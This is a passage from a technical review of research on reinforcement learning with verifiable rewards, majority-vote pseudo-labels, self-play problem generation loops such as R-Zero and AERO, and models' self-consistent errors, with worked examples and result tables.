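Most research on this question is about a closely related method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program rewards the model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues argue that this method mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

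Their measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 92%. If training raises the first problem's rate to 100% and lowers the second's to zero, both figures become 50%. The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model would probably solve within 256 attempts.

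Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems at *k* = 1, but their base models overtook them as *k* rose, often after tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised accuracy at every *k*.

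In ReST-EM, by contrast, the trained PaLM 2 model beat its base model at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tested. They ran only a few rounds, restarted from the base model each time and capped the number of solutions per problem. Any of these choices might have preserved variety, but no experiment has isolated the reason.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in a sense the base model can already produce every solution. But if it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 50% would strictly be sharpening, but it would be a new ability for anyone using the model.

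One reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained for longer found strategies that base models did not reach even with extensive sampling.

Models may also gain new abilities by combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to predict the output of individual string functions. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one function to the output of another, and the skill carried over to pairs it had not practised and to chains of more than two functions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions with new structures,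 although some structures remained difficult.

Other experiments found less transfer. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from problems with two linked parts to problems with three to five, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model made no progress even though it could solve each part alone. The paper notes that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

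A plausible way to reconcile these findings is that the model must combine skills correctly at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Shin and colleagues saw this with strings that needed four operations. Accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone, but reached 50% to 61% when the model was first trained briefly on assembled labels. Once a model can combine two parts, practice on two-part problems helps with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems, instead of only single ones, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%.

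By 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether this training amplifies existing solutions. *AGPO* (2026) takes this as established. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, while the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256.

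These results weaken Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because overall pass@256 can fall despite real gains. But the losses they measured are also real, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that most of its method's benefit came from not losing problems the base model could solve. Yue and colleagues also trained on fixed sets of problems, so their results don't rule out further progress when new problems get harder as the model improves.

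That would require known answers to increasingly hard problems, and eventually nobody may have them. Zelikman and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the answer most chains reach could replace the known one.

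## Majority votes as labels for contest mathematics

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023), Huang, Gu and colleagues replaced the known answers with a majority vote among a model's own solutions. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, combined the vote with reinforcement learning and called the method *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), because the model trains on the test questions themselves, though without their answers. For each problem:

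1. The model writes a set of solutions, often 64.
2. A program takes the commonest final answer as the label.
3. Each solution that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
4. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The updated model then votes again, so the labels can change during training. All the votes come from one model, so they are more likely to share a mistake than the outputs of Lee and colleagues' separately trained models.

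### A right majority and a wrong one

Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to each of two problems, with these invented vote counts:

- **How many diagonals does a ten-sided polygon have?** The correct answer is 35, which gets 32 votes. Another 16 solutions count every diagonal twice and answer 70. The other 16 votes are scattered.
- **How many pairs of integers satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 25?** The correct answer is 12, but 32 solutions overlook pairs containing a zero, such as (0, 5), and answer 8. Only 16 answer 12, and the other 16 votes are scattered.

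The counts are the same, so training treats the two problems the same way. Suppose each update doubles the odds of the winning answer and shrinks all other answers in proportion. (Real updates are usually much smaller.)

| Updates | Share of the winning answer (35 or 8) | Share of the runner-up (70 or 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

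Accuracy on the first problem rises from 50% to 99.9%, while accuracy on the second falls from 25% to 0.05%. More generally, if each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by some factor above 1, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) describes this as the standard account of training on majority votes.

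If the account were complete, a model's single-attempt accuracy could rise no higher than the accuracy of its first majority vote. In the example, average accuracy rises from 37.5% towards 50%, because one of the two majority answers is right.

### How often the majority is wrong

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of problems on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. The following shares are calculated from the accuracy of majority voting in that paper's experiments and in Wilson and colleagues', for models that had not yet trained on votes. AMC and AIME are American school contests, and AIME is the harder.

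| Problems | Model | Votes per problem | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 35% |
| AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 51% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 81% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 64 | 25% |
| MATH-500, hardest level only | Qwen3-4B-Base | 64 | 49% |
| DeepScaleR training problems | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16 | 66% |

For the larger model, the majority was wrong on about one in six of the easier MATH-500 problems and on half of the hardest.

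A wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong. Suppose 20% of solutions agree on a wrong answer, which becomes the label, while 5% are correct and the other 75% give various other wrong answers. The 75% still correctly get a reward of 0. Wilson and colleagues found that only 7.5% of the rewards from voting were wrong on problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved in some attempts but not all.

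### The gains

Despite all these wrong labels, accuracy rose considerably. Liao and colleagues give these scores before and after TTRL, some of them taken from the original paper:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7%, 15.8% | 28.6%, 48.9% | 32.7%, 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0%, 13.3% | 19.4%, 31.3% | 43.9%, 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0%, 36.4% | 12.5%, 71.7% | 50.4%, 88.4% |

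Some of the improvement is probably in format, such as finishing within the length limit and marking the final answer as required. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained only on the 30 AIME questions, where most majority answers were wrong, its MATH-500 score still rose from 32.7% to 65.5%. Most of its gain on MATH-500 therefore didn't require voting on MATH-500 problems. Qwen models are also known to improve with rewards unrelated to correctness.

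Zuo and colleagues report that a trained model can be more accurate than the votes it learned from. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 73.0% on MATH-500 in a single attempt, while a vote among 16 answers from the untrained model was right 65.0% of the time. The trained model did no better than the untrained model's vote on AMC (48.9% against 49.4%) or AIME (15.8% against 19.2%). Those two results fit the standard account, but the MATH-500 result doesn't, so training on some problems must have helped with others.

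### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. The outcome differed between models, according to approximate final scores that Wilson and colleagues read off the paper's graphs. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model reached 78.5% on MATH-500, about the same as after training on true answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached only 71%, compared with 86.5% after training on true answers.

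The reward can be high even when the answers are wrong. A model that answered "1" to every problem would get full reward, since all its solutions would agree. Wilson and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. In a run that rewarded agreement, the gap between average reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while in a run that rewarded correct answers it stayed at 9 to 10.

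In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes separately on true answers, on all majority votes, and on majority votes with the wrong ones left out. Accuracy improved briefly and then fell fast when the models trained on all the votes, but it stayed stable when the wrong votes were left out. The share of correct labels was falling before accuracy dropped sharply, as in the error avalanches in arithmetic.

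Leaving out the wrong votes requires the true answers, so this test can help find the cause but can't be used as a fix when those answers are unknown. It also makes other explanations less likely, such as too much training on the same problems.

### Why many wrong votes can do little harm

The standard account treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 256 problems per step, once with true answers as labels and once with majority votes. They also found that in batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own label contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. The rest came from the other problems in the batch.

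Wrong labels therefore do damage mainly when they push the parameters in a common direction. If *B* pushes of similar size share a direction, their total grows in proportion to *B*. If their directions are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the total grows only like √*B*. Let *ε* be the share of wrong labels, *ρ*ₑ the average alignment between the errors they cause, and *ρ* the average alignment between the updates that true labels would give. If errors and true updates are about equally large for a single problem, then

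(misdirection ÷ true update)² = *ε* × (1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*ₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*)

where *misdirection* is the part of the total error at right angles to the true update.

Suppose half the labels are wrong and *ρ* is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (*ρ*ₑ = 0), misdirection is 29% of the true update with 256 problems and 10% with 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the true updates (*ρ*ₑ = 0.02), misdirection is 54% with 256 problems, and no batch size brings it below 50%.

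In the model that Wilson and colleagues trained, the errors from voting were about as unrelated to one another as those from random rewards. At the start, their average alignment was below 0.0005, compared with 0.022 for true updates on problems where the majority was right. Across five models, after correction for sampling noise, the updates from votes and from true answers pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

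The researchers then reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing up to 30% at random didn't change the direction of the update. But when they reversed 20%, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the updates from true and corrupted rewards fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). At 30%, it was slightly negative. Lee and colleagues' addition models were similarly robust to many random labels but not to their own systematic mistakes.

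The vote-trained model also corrected some wrong majorities on problems it had not trained on. Of 66 hard MATH-500 problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 (20%) had a correct majority after 20 steps, while about 7% would change through chance differences between samples. Only 3 of 68 correct majorities became wrong.

Training on true answers still gave a better final model than training on majority votes. Majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as labels and to 84.5% with true answers. In an earlier comparison, doubling the batch didn't close the gap, so misdirection within single steps can't fully explain it. Over the nine steps the researchers compared, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

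It also matters that the votes come from the current model. At step 20, the original model's votes were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% correct against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes.

These results are consistent with the collapses. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 26 steps, too few to cover their 29,000 problems once, while Wang and colleagues went through their training set twice. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble if training repeats the same problems until errors build up, or if many problems share a misconception. Their vote-trained model's output also became sharply more random after step 15, a stage they did not analyse. Their evidence explains why training on votes works early on, but doesn't show that it stays safe.

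### Starting from labelled easy problems

TTRL starts without any trusted labels. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, describe a method called EasyRL that is closer to the loop in the first section. They took 2,000 problems with known answers, rated 3.0 to 4.5 for difficulty on a ten-point scale, and 18,000 harder ones, rated 5 to 10, whose answers they hid from the model. After training on the easy problems, the model labels the harder ones in three rounds:

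1. It answers each remaining problem twice. If the answers agree, that answer becomes the label.
2. If they disagree, the model sees both answers and either picks one or solves the problem again.
3. Of the problems with disagreement, the method keeps the 30% on which the model seems least uncertain.
4. The model trains on the kept labels and the 2,000 trusted ones. The remaining problems wait for the next round.

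The paper's main text describes step 3 as a cutoff of 0.3 on the *entropy* of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. But two different answers have an entropy of about 0.69, so that rule would reject every problem on which the model's two answers differed. The appendix gives the 30% rule, and the reported numbers match it. In the first round, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave matching answers on 16.5% of the 18,000 problems, or about 2,975. Adding 30% of the other 15,025 gives 7,483, the number of labels the paper reports. Most of the labels therefore came from problems on which the model's answers differed.

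Yu and colleagues report that label quality improves from round to round. This is true if each new model labels the whole set of harder problems again, but in rounds 2 and 3 the models trained only on labels for the leftover problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were:

| Round | Correct labels when applied to the whole set | New labels used for training | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|
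| 1 | 41% | 7,844 | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 4,289 | 29% |
| 3 | 46% | 1,055 | 14% |

By the third round, 86% of the new labels were wrong. The trusted labels probably limited the effect of these errors. Each round trained on the trusted labels and only that round's new labels, so the trusted share of the training data grew from 20% to 65%. Across all the training data, about 47% of labels were wrong in the first round, 48% in the second and 30% in the third.

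The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.5% to 45.3%, 46.6% and 50.6% over three rounds. Training on the easy labelled problems alone gave 43.3%, and training with true answers to all 20,000 problems gave 49.5%. But nearly all the gain in the third round came from four more correct answers on AIME and two more on a 40-question AMC test, so it could be due to chance. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for five rounds. Its average was 40.3% after the third, 40.4% after the fourth and 39.5% after the fifth, which they attribute to accumulating label noise.

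The results suggest that models can improve when trained on many wrong labels if enough trusted ones remain in the training data. They don't show that the loop can keep labelling harder problems accurately.

### What repairs to voting can fix

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a vote can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be right but happen to appear too few times in the samples, or the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong.

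Suppose a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. The less likely answer wins 41% of votes with 5 samples, about 21% with 65 and less than 0.1% with 1,001. More samples therefore make a correct label more likely if the 55% answer is correct, but less likely if the 45% answer is. According to the paper, there is generally no way to detect that the model's most likely answer is wrong without outside supervision. The paper's method addresses only the errors that come from having too few samples, by making updates more cautious when a different sample could easily have changed the winner. It matched or beat the strongest earlier TTRL method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

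The problem about pairs of integers, where 8 beats the correct answer of 12, shows what the other repairs can do.

Some methods try to stop the winning answer from crowding out the others. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) keeps the majority vote but also rewards novel solutions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards all information about the losing answers, and bases rewards on the distribution of answers instead. This could keep 12 from disappearing, so that a later vote might still choose it, but variety alone provides no evidence that 12 is better than 8.

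The RESTRAIN method gives partial weight to several answers and penalises solutions in which the model has little confidence. Wilson and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six benchmarks from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 51.4% for training on true answers. On the four mathematics benchmarks, it achieved about 80% of the gain from true answers. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward an answer only if agreement is strong, and otherwise use negative labels to rule answers out. A strict threshold would reject the wrong answer 8 at 50% of the votes but accept it at 94%, so this approach can't catch errors the model makes consistently.

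Liao and colleagues had a second language model write a short Python program to recompute each solution's answer. If the program's result matches the answer, the solution gets five votes instead of one. Suppose the check confirms six of the 16 solutions that give the correct answer, 12, and mistakenly confirms one of the 32 that give 8. Then 12 has 10 + 30 = 40 votes and 8 has 31 + 5 = 36, so the label is now correct.

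This method beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons across five models and three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The check changed the label on just 5.4% of AIME problems, even though the majority answer was wrong on far more of them, because it can only change the label to an answer that some solution has already reached.

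The learned checker used with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B judged about 73% of solutions correctly. Counting only the solutions it approved worked less well than giving them extra votes. A checker with 0.5 billion parameters gave worse results than plain voting, often because it copied the proposed answer into a program that only printed it. With an exact solver as the checking tool, accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain voting lowered it to 48.6%.

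Wang and colleagues look for the few problems on which a true label would change training most. For each problem, they list the rewards based on the majority vote and those based on the true answer, then adjust each list by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The distance between the adjusted lists measures how misleading the vote is.

For the problem about pairs of integers, this distance is 14.2 out of a possible 16. If no solution had reached the correct answer, 12, the distance would be 8, because the correct answer would give every solution a reward of 0 and the model would learn nothing. The measure therefore gives higher values to problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong.

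Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict which votes are reliable and which of the others are most misleading. It keeps the first group, buys true answers for the second and drops the rest. With true answers for 20% of problems, average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model size (parameters) | Votes only | 20% true answers, chosen at random | 20% true answers, chosen by CARE | All true answers |
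|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Giving the model true answers for a random 20% of problems made almost no difference when it still trained on majority votes for the other 80%. The model did better when the researchers discarded those votes and trained it only on the true answers.

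## Models that write their own harder problems

Training on majority votes still requires someone to supply the problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed that need in *R-Zero*, where a language model also writes the problems and is rewarded for making them hard. The problems get harder as the model improves, so nobody has to schedule their difficulty. But the reward favours problems whose majority-vote labels are unreliable.

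### A challenger and a solver

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model. The *challenger* writes mathematics problems and the *solver* answers them. A round has four steps:

1. The challenger writes a batch of problems, and the solver answers each one several times.
2. The challenger trains to write problems on which the solver's answers split about evenly.
3. The updated challenger writes a larger set. The commonest answer to each problem becomes its label, and a filter drops problems on which the solver agrees with itself too much or too little.
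4. The solver trains on the remaining labels.

If *p* is the share of answers that match the commonest one, the challenger's reward is

reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½| − repetition penalty

Before the penalty, the challenger's reward for a problem is 1 if half of the answers agree, 0.2 if 90% agree and 0 if all agree. The penalty grows with the share of similar problems in the batch, so the challenger gains little by rewording one good problem.

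Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reran R-Zero on two Qwen3 base models. The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 41.9% to 48.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 53.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model improved most on GSM8K, from 72.6% to 90.6%. But when Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model in *J-Zero*, it scored 87.0% on GSM8K before R-Zero training and 92.3% after. The two teams must have prompted the model or scored its answers differently to get such different starting scores, so much of the 18-point gain probably doesn't reflect an improvement in mathematical ability.

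### Why the reward favours unreliable labels

When half of the solver's answers to a problem agree, the challenger gets the full reward however the other half are distributed, because the formula uses only the share of the most common answer. The label is probably right if the other answers are scattered, but it is close to a coin flip if nearly all of them agree on one rival answer. A badly worded problem can also split the answers, and then there may be no right label.

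Keeping only problems with near-unanimous answers would give better labels but teach the solver little. When every answer matches the label, every answer gets the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over another. If *p* is the fraction of answers that match, the variance of the rewards is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the answers match, 0.09 when 90% do and zero when all do. Chu and colleagues cite a proof that the expected improvement from a problem is at least proportional to this variance. The reward defines what counts as improvement, so if the label is wrong and half the answers match it, training pushes the solver strongly towards the wrong answer.

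The filter can therefore make the label error rate worse. Take 1,000 invented problems:

| Agreement among answers | Problems | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 380 |
| Medium | 400 | 260 |
| Low | 200 | 40 |

Overall, 32% of the labels are wrong. Keeping only the medium group raises that to 35%. The filter accepts 38% of the correct labels but 44% of the wrong ones, so *a*/*b* in the filter formula from the first section is about 0.87. Only 5% of the labels in the high-agreement group are wrong, but the solver has mostly mastered those problems.

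### Label accuracy from round to round

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, measured how quickly labels deteriorate in a similar loop. One model writes 1,000 problems per round, answers each 16 times, and trains on those whose answers are moderately spread. The researchers measure spread by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if all 16 answers agree and 1 if they all differ. They keep problems between 0.3 and 0.7, equivalent to about 2.3 to 7 equally common answers. An even split between two answers scores only 0.25, so AERO treats the problem as mastered. AERO therefore tends to select problems with more scattered answers than R-Zero needs, and the most common answer to such a problem may have only a few votes.

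To get better labels, the researchers take the two most common answers to a problem. They tell the model that the first is wrong and have it solve the problem again, then repeat this for the second answer. If the two new solutions give the same answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the researchers drop the problem from the solver's training data.

In the earlier problem about pairs of integers, 8 got more votes than the correct answer, 12. A model told that 8 is wrong may notice the missing pairs and answer 12. When it is told that 12 is wrong, it must still answer 12 for the two solutions to agree. If it answers 8 instead, they disagree and no wrong label is accepted.

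For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shares of correct labels were:

| Round | Majority vote | AERO's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 50.9% |

While the model's votes on its new problems got worse over the same five rounds, the share of those problems in the target range, which it was rewarded for hitting, rose from 47.5% to 70.9%.

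The check may score higher partly because it doesn't label problems on which the new solutions disagree. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they scored the votes on the same problems. They also used answers from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, in place of true answers. If DeepSeek-R1 makes more mistakes on harder problems, some of the measured decline comes from those mistakes.

The model's average on nine benchmarks still rose from 45.7% to 48.5% with the check and to 46.9% with majority votes, taking the best of five rounds in each case.

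Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, had people verify the reference answers. Their method, DiagEvo, keeps R-Zero's reward but tells the challenger what the solver has been getting wrong. A separate language model compares a solution that disagrees with the majority label to one that agrees, finds the first step where they diverge, and records a general cause, such as failing to check that a solution is allowed in the original equation. The challenger writes some problems to target recorded causes and others freely. It stops targeting a cause once the solver's answers to problems about it agree 70% of the time on average.

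To address the coin-flip problem, DiagEvo also requires the winning answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. With 12 votes, it rejects a 6–4 lead but accepts a 6–3 lead, where the remaining votes went to other answers.

In each round, the researchers had three versions of the solver vote on 200 generated problems. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, proposed reference answers, which people checked and corrected. The solver trained without the memory or the extra filter, which is close to R-Zero's own procedure, labeled 83% of the problems correctly in round 1 and 65% in round 5. On the same round-5 problems, the solver trained with the memory labeled 72% correctly, and the one trained with both the memory and the filter labeled 75% correctly.

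The 35% and 65% come from different tests, so they don't show that AERO's labels are worse than R-Zero's. Gao and colleagues tested a different model from Wei and colleagues, and used university-level problems in mathematics and physics rather than competition mathematics. The two loops also aim for different spreads of answers, and the true answers came from different sources. DiagEvo's figures come from votes taken after each round's training, so they aren't exactly the error rates of the labels the solver trained on.

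### Harder problems or a worse solver

Label accuracy can fall because the problems get harder or because the solver gets worse. A figure for each round's solver on that round's problems can't tell these apart, since both change at once. A researcher can separate them by holding one fixed:

- **Same solver, new problems.** If its accuracy falls from one set to the next, the problems are harder for it.
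- **Same problems, new solver.** If accuracy falls from one version to the next, the solver has become worse at those problems.

A full comparison would test every round's solver on every round's problems, using trusted answers.

Wei and colleagues did part of this by giving each round's problems to a fixed copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Its error rate rose over the rounds, both with and without the memory, so the problems did become harder. They also compared three solvers on the same round-5 problems. Difficulty can't explain the gap between 65% and 75% in that comparison, so training mattered as well.

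The weaker solver could have produced that gap without losing ability. In a run without the memory but with the extra filter, the solver's average on five mathematics benchmarks fell half a point, from a peak of 69.5% in round 3 to 69.0% in round 5. That loss is small next to an 18-point fall in label accuracy, so most of the fall probably came from problems getting harder faster than the solver improved.

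AERO's label figures don't separate the two causes, but its benchmarks use fixed problems with known answers. Benchmark scores generally rose over the five rounds, which suggests that harder problems caused most of the fall in label accuracy. But benchmarks can miss a loss of skill on the kinds of problem the model writes for itself.

Problems can also become harder without teaching the solver much. A long story with irrelevant details, for example, may lower the solver's accuracy without requiring any new mathematics. Yu and colleagues found that the variety of R-Zero's problems fell sharply in the first 50 training steps. It then seemed to recover, but only because the problems had become much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs of words. In DiagEvo, the average problem grew from 46 to 169 words without the memory, but stayed near 73 words with it.

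### Answers from running code

The conflict between hard problems and reliable labels disappears if something other than the solver provides the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes and solves tasks about computer programs. Each task is to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Running the code checks the answer. If the program gives the same result every time, this is an exact verifier for the task as stated, much as Lean is for conjectures that a model writes itself.

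Exact answers allow a different reward. *Absolute Zero* gives a task a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. If majority votes determined the label for such a task, any wrong answer that appeared twice could outvote the correct one.

The exact labels did not lead to higher benchmark scores than R-Zero's votes. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, *Absolute Zero* averaged 46.9% with the smaller Qwen3 model and 52.8% with the larger one, both about a point below R-Zero. But *Absolute Zero* trained on code while the benchmarks covered mathematics and general knowledge, and its scores came from an earlier paper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

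### A small share of human examples

Yu and colleagues kept majority votes but added human-labelled examples. Their method, R-Few, uses about 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1% or 5%) from a dataset of 232,000 questions. The challenger gets zero to five of them each time it writes a problem, and the solver trains on them alongside the generated problems.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
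|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few, 1% of human data | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% of human data | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner, all human data | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The problems kept a steady length and stayed varied, so the examples seem to stop the drift towards long-winded problems. The examples also add trusted labels to the solver's training data, as in EasyRL. The experiments don't show how much each effect contributed. Using 1% of the human data helped, but the smaller model did clearly better with all of it.

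### Comparisons built from subtasks

Many tasks, such as writing a resignation email or planning a trip, have no single correct answer to vote on. J-Zero therefore uses a third model, the *judge*, which scores the solver's responses. The challenger earns more when the scores are low, and the solver earns more when they are high. Chu and colleagues also retrain the judge in every round on pairs of responses, and they decide which response is better from how each was produced:

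- The solver's response should beat the challenger's, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- A response assembled from the solver's answers to three to five subtasks should beat its direct response. This is the idea behind iterated amplification.

To test these assumptions, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better response in each pair. It preferred the solver's response to the challenger's in 87.9% of pairs in the first round and about 66% later. Assembled responses won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and stayed below 50% until the fourth, then reached roughly 70% to 80%. Splitting a task helps only once the solver can do the parts well, as Shin and colleagues found with weak components.

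The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair. If Claude's verdicts were right, only about 55% of the first round's labels were correct, barely better than chance. The errors probably did limited damage because the judge was already a trained reward model before the loop began and each round used only about 500 pairs. On a separate test of judges, its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run.

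These percentages measure agreement with another model's preferences, so they can't be compared with the answer accuracies for AERO and DiagEvo, but they are ambiguous in the same way. Chu and colleagues say agreement fell from 87.9% to 66% because the tasks got harder and both models do badly on them. The solver's rising benchmark scores fit that explanation, but the researchers did not compare the models on a fixed set of tasks.

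### How long each loop keeps improving

| Loop | Source of labels or rewards | Best round | Rounds reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, rerun by Chu and colleagues | Majority vote | 2 | Declined after 2 |
| DiagEvo without memory | Majority vote with a clear lead | 3 | 7 |
| DiagEvo | Majority vote with a clear lead | 5 | 7 |
| AERO | Agreement between new solutions | 5 on most benchmarks | 5 |
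| J-Zero with a fixed judge | Judge's scores | Levels off after 3 | – |
| J-Zero | Retrained judge's scores | 10 | 10 |

R-Few levelled off later than R-Zero in the runs by Yu and colleagues, who give only final scores for *Absolute Zero*.

A loop can also stall for reasons other than wrong labels. J-Zero probably stalled because its fixed judge stopped distinguishing good responses from better ones. In AERO, mathematics scores fell below their starting point when the model trained on problem-writing and answering data from the same round. They kept rising when it trained on new problem-writing data with answering data from the previous round. Gao and colleagues explain that with same-round data, the solver learns faster than the problem writer, so the next problems are too easy.

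The number of rounds is a poor measure of how far a loop can go, because rounds differ in size. The solver trains on 1,920 problems per round in J-Zero and up to 3,072 in DiagEvo. Ten rounds of J-Zero therefore use about as many problems as six full rounds of DiagEvo, which peaked after five rounds. Chu and colleagues also ended each run as soon as its average fell on either the tasks with checkable answers or the open-ended ones. A chance dip could therefore end a run early, and R-Zero could be stopped for a drop on open-ended tasks, although it was designed only for checkable answers.

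## Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Some of a model's wrong answers don't vary from one sample to the next, though majority votes and agreement filters assume they do. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, test for this by taking the model's greedy answer to a question and then drawing 15 more answers with some randomness. A wrong greedy answer is a *self-consistent error* if the other 15 all mean the same thing as it does, and an *inconsistent error* if any of them differs.

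Requiring a wrong answer to appear in all 15 random samples is a strict test. A wrong answer that appears in 95% of samples would meet it only 46% of the time, yet it would win practically every vote.

### Larger models and hidden errors

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using questions from SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes.

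The researchers then tested four kinds of error detector. They scored each by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the scores were:

| What the detector uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
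| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

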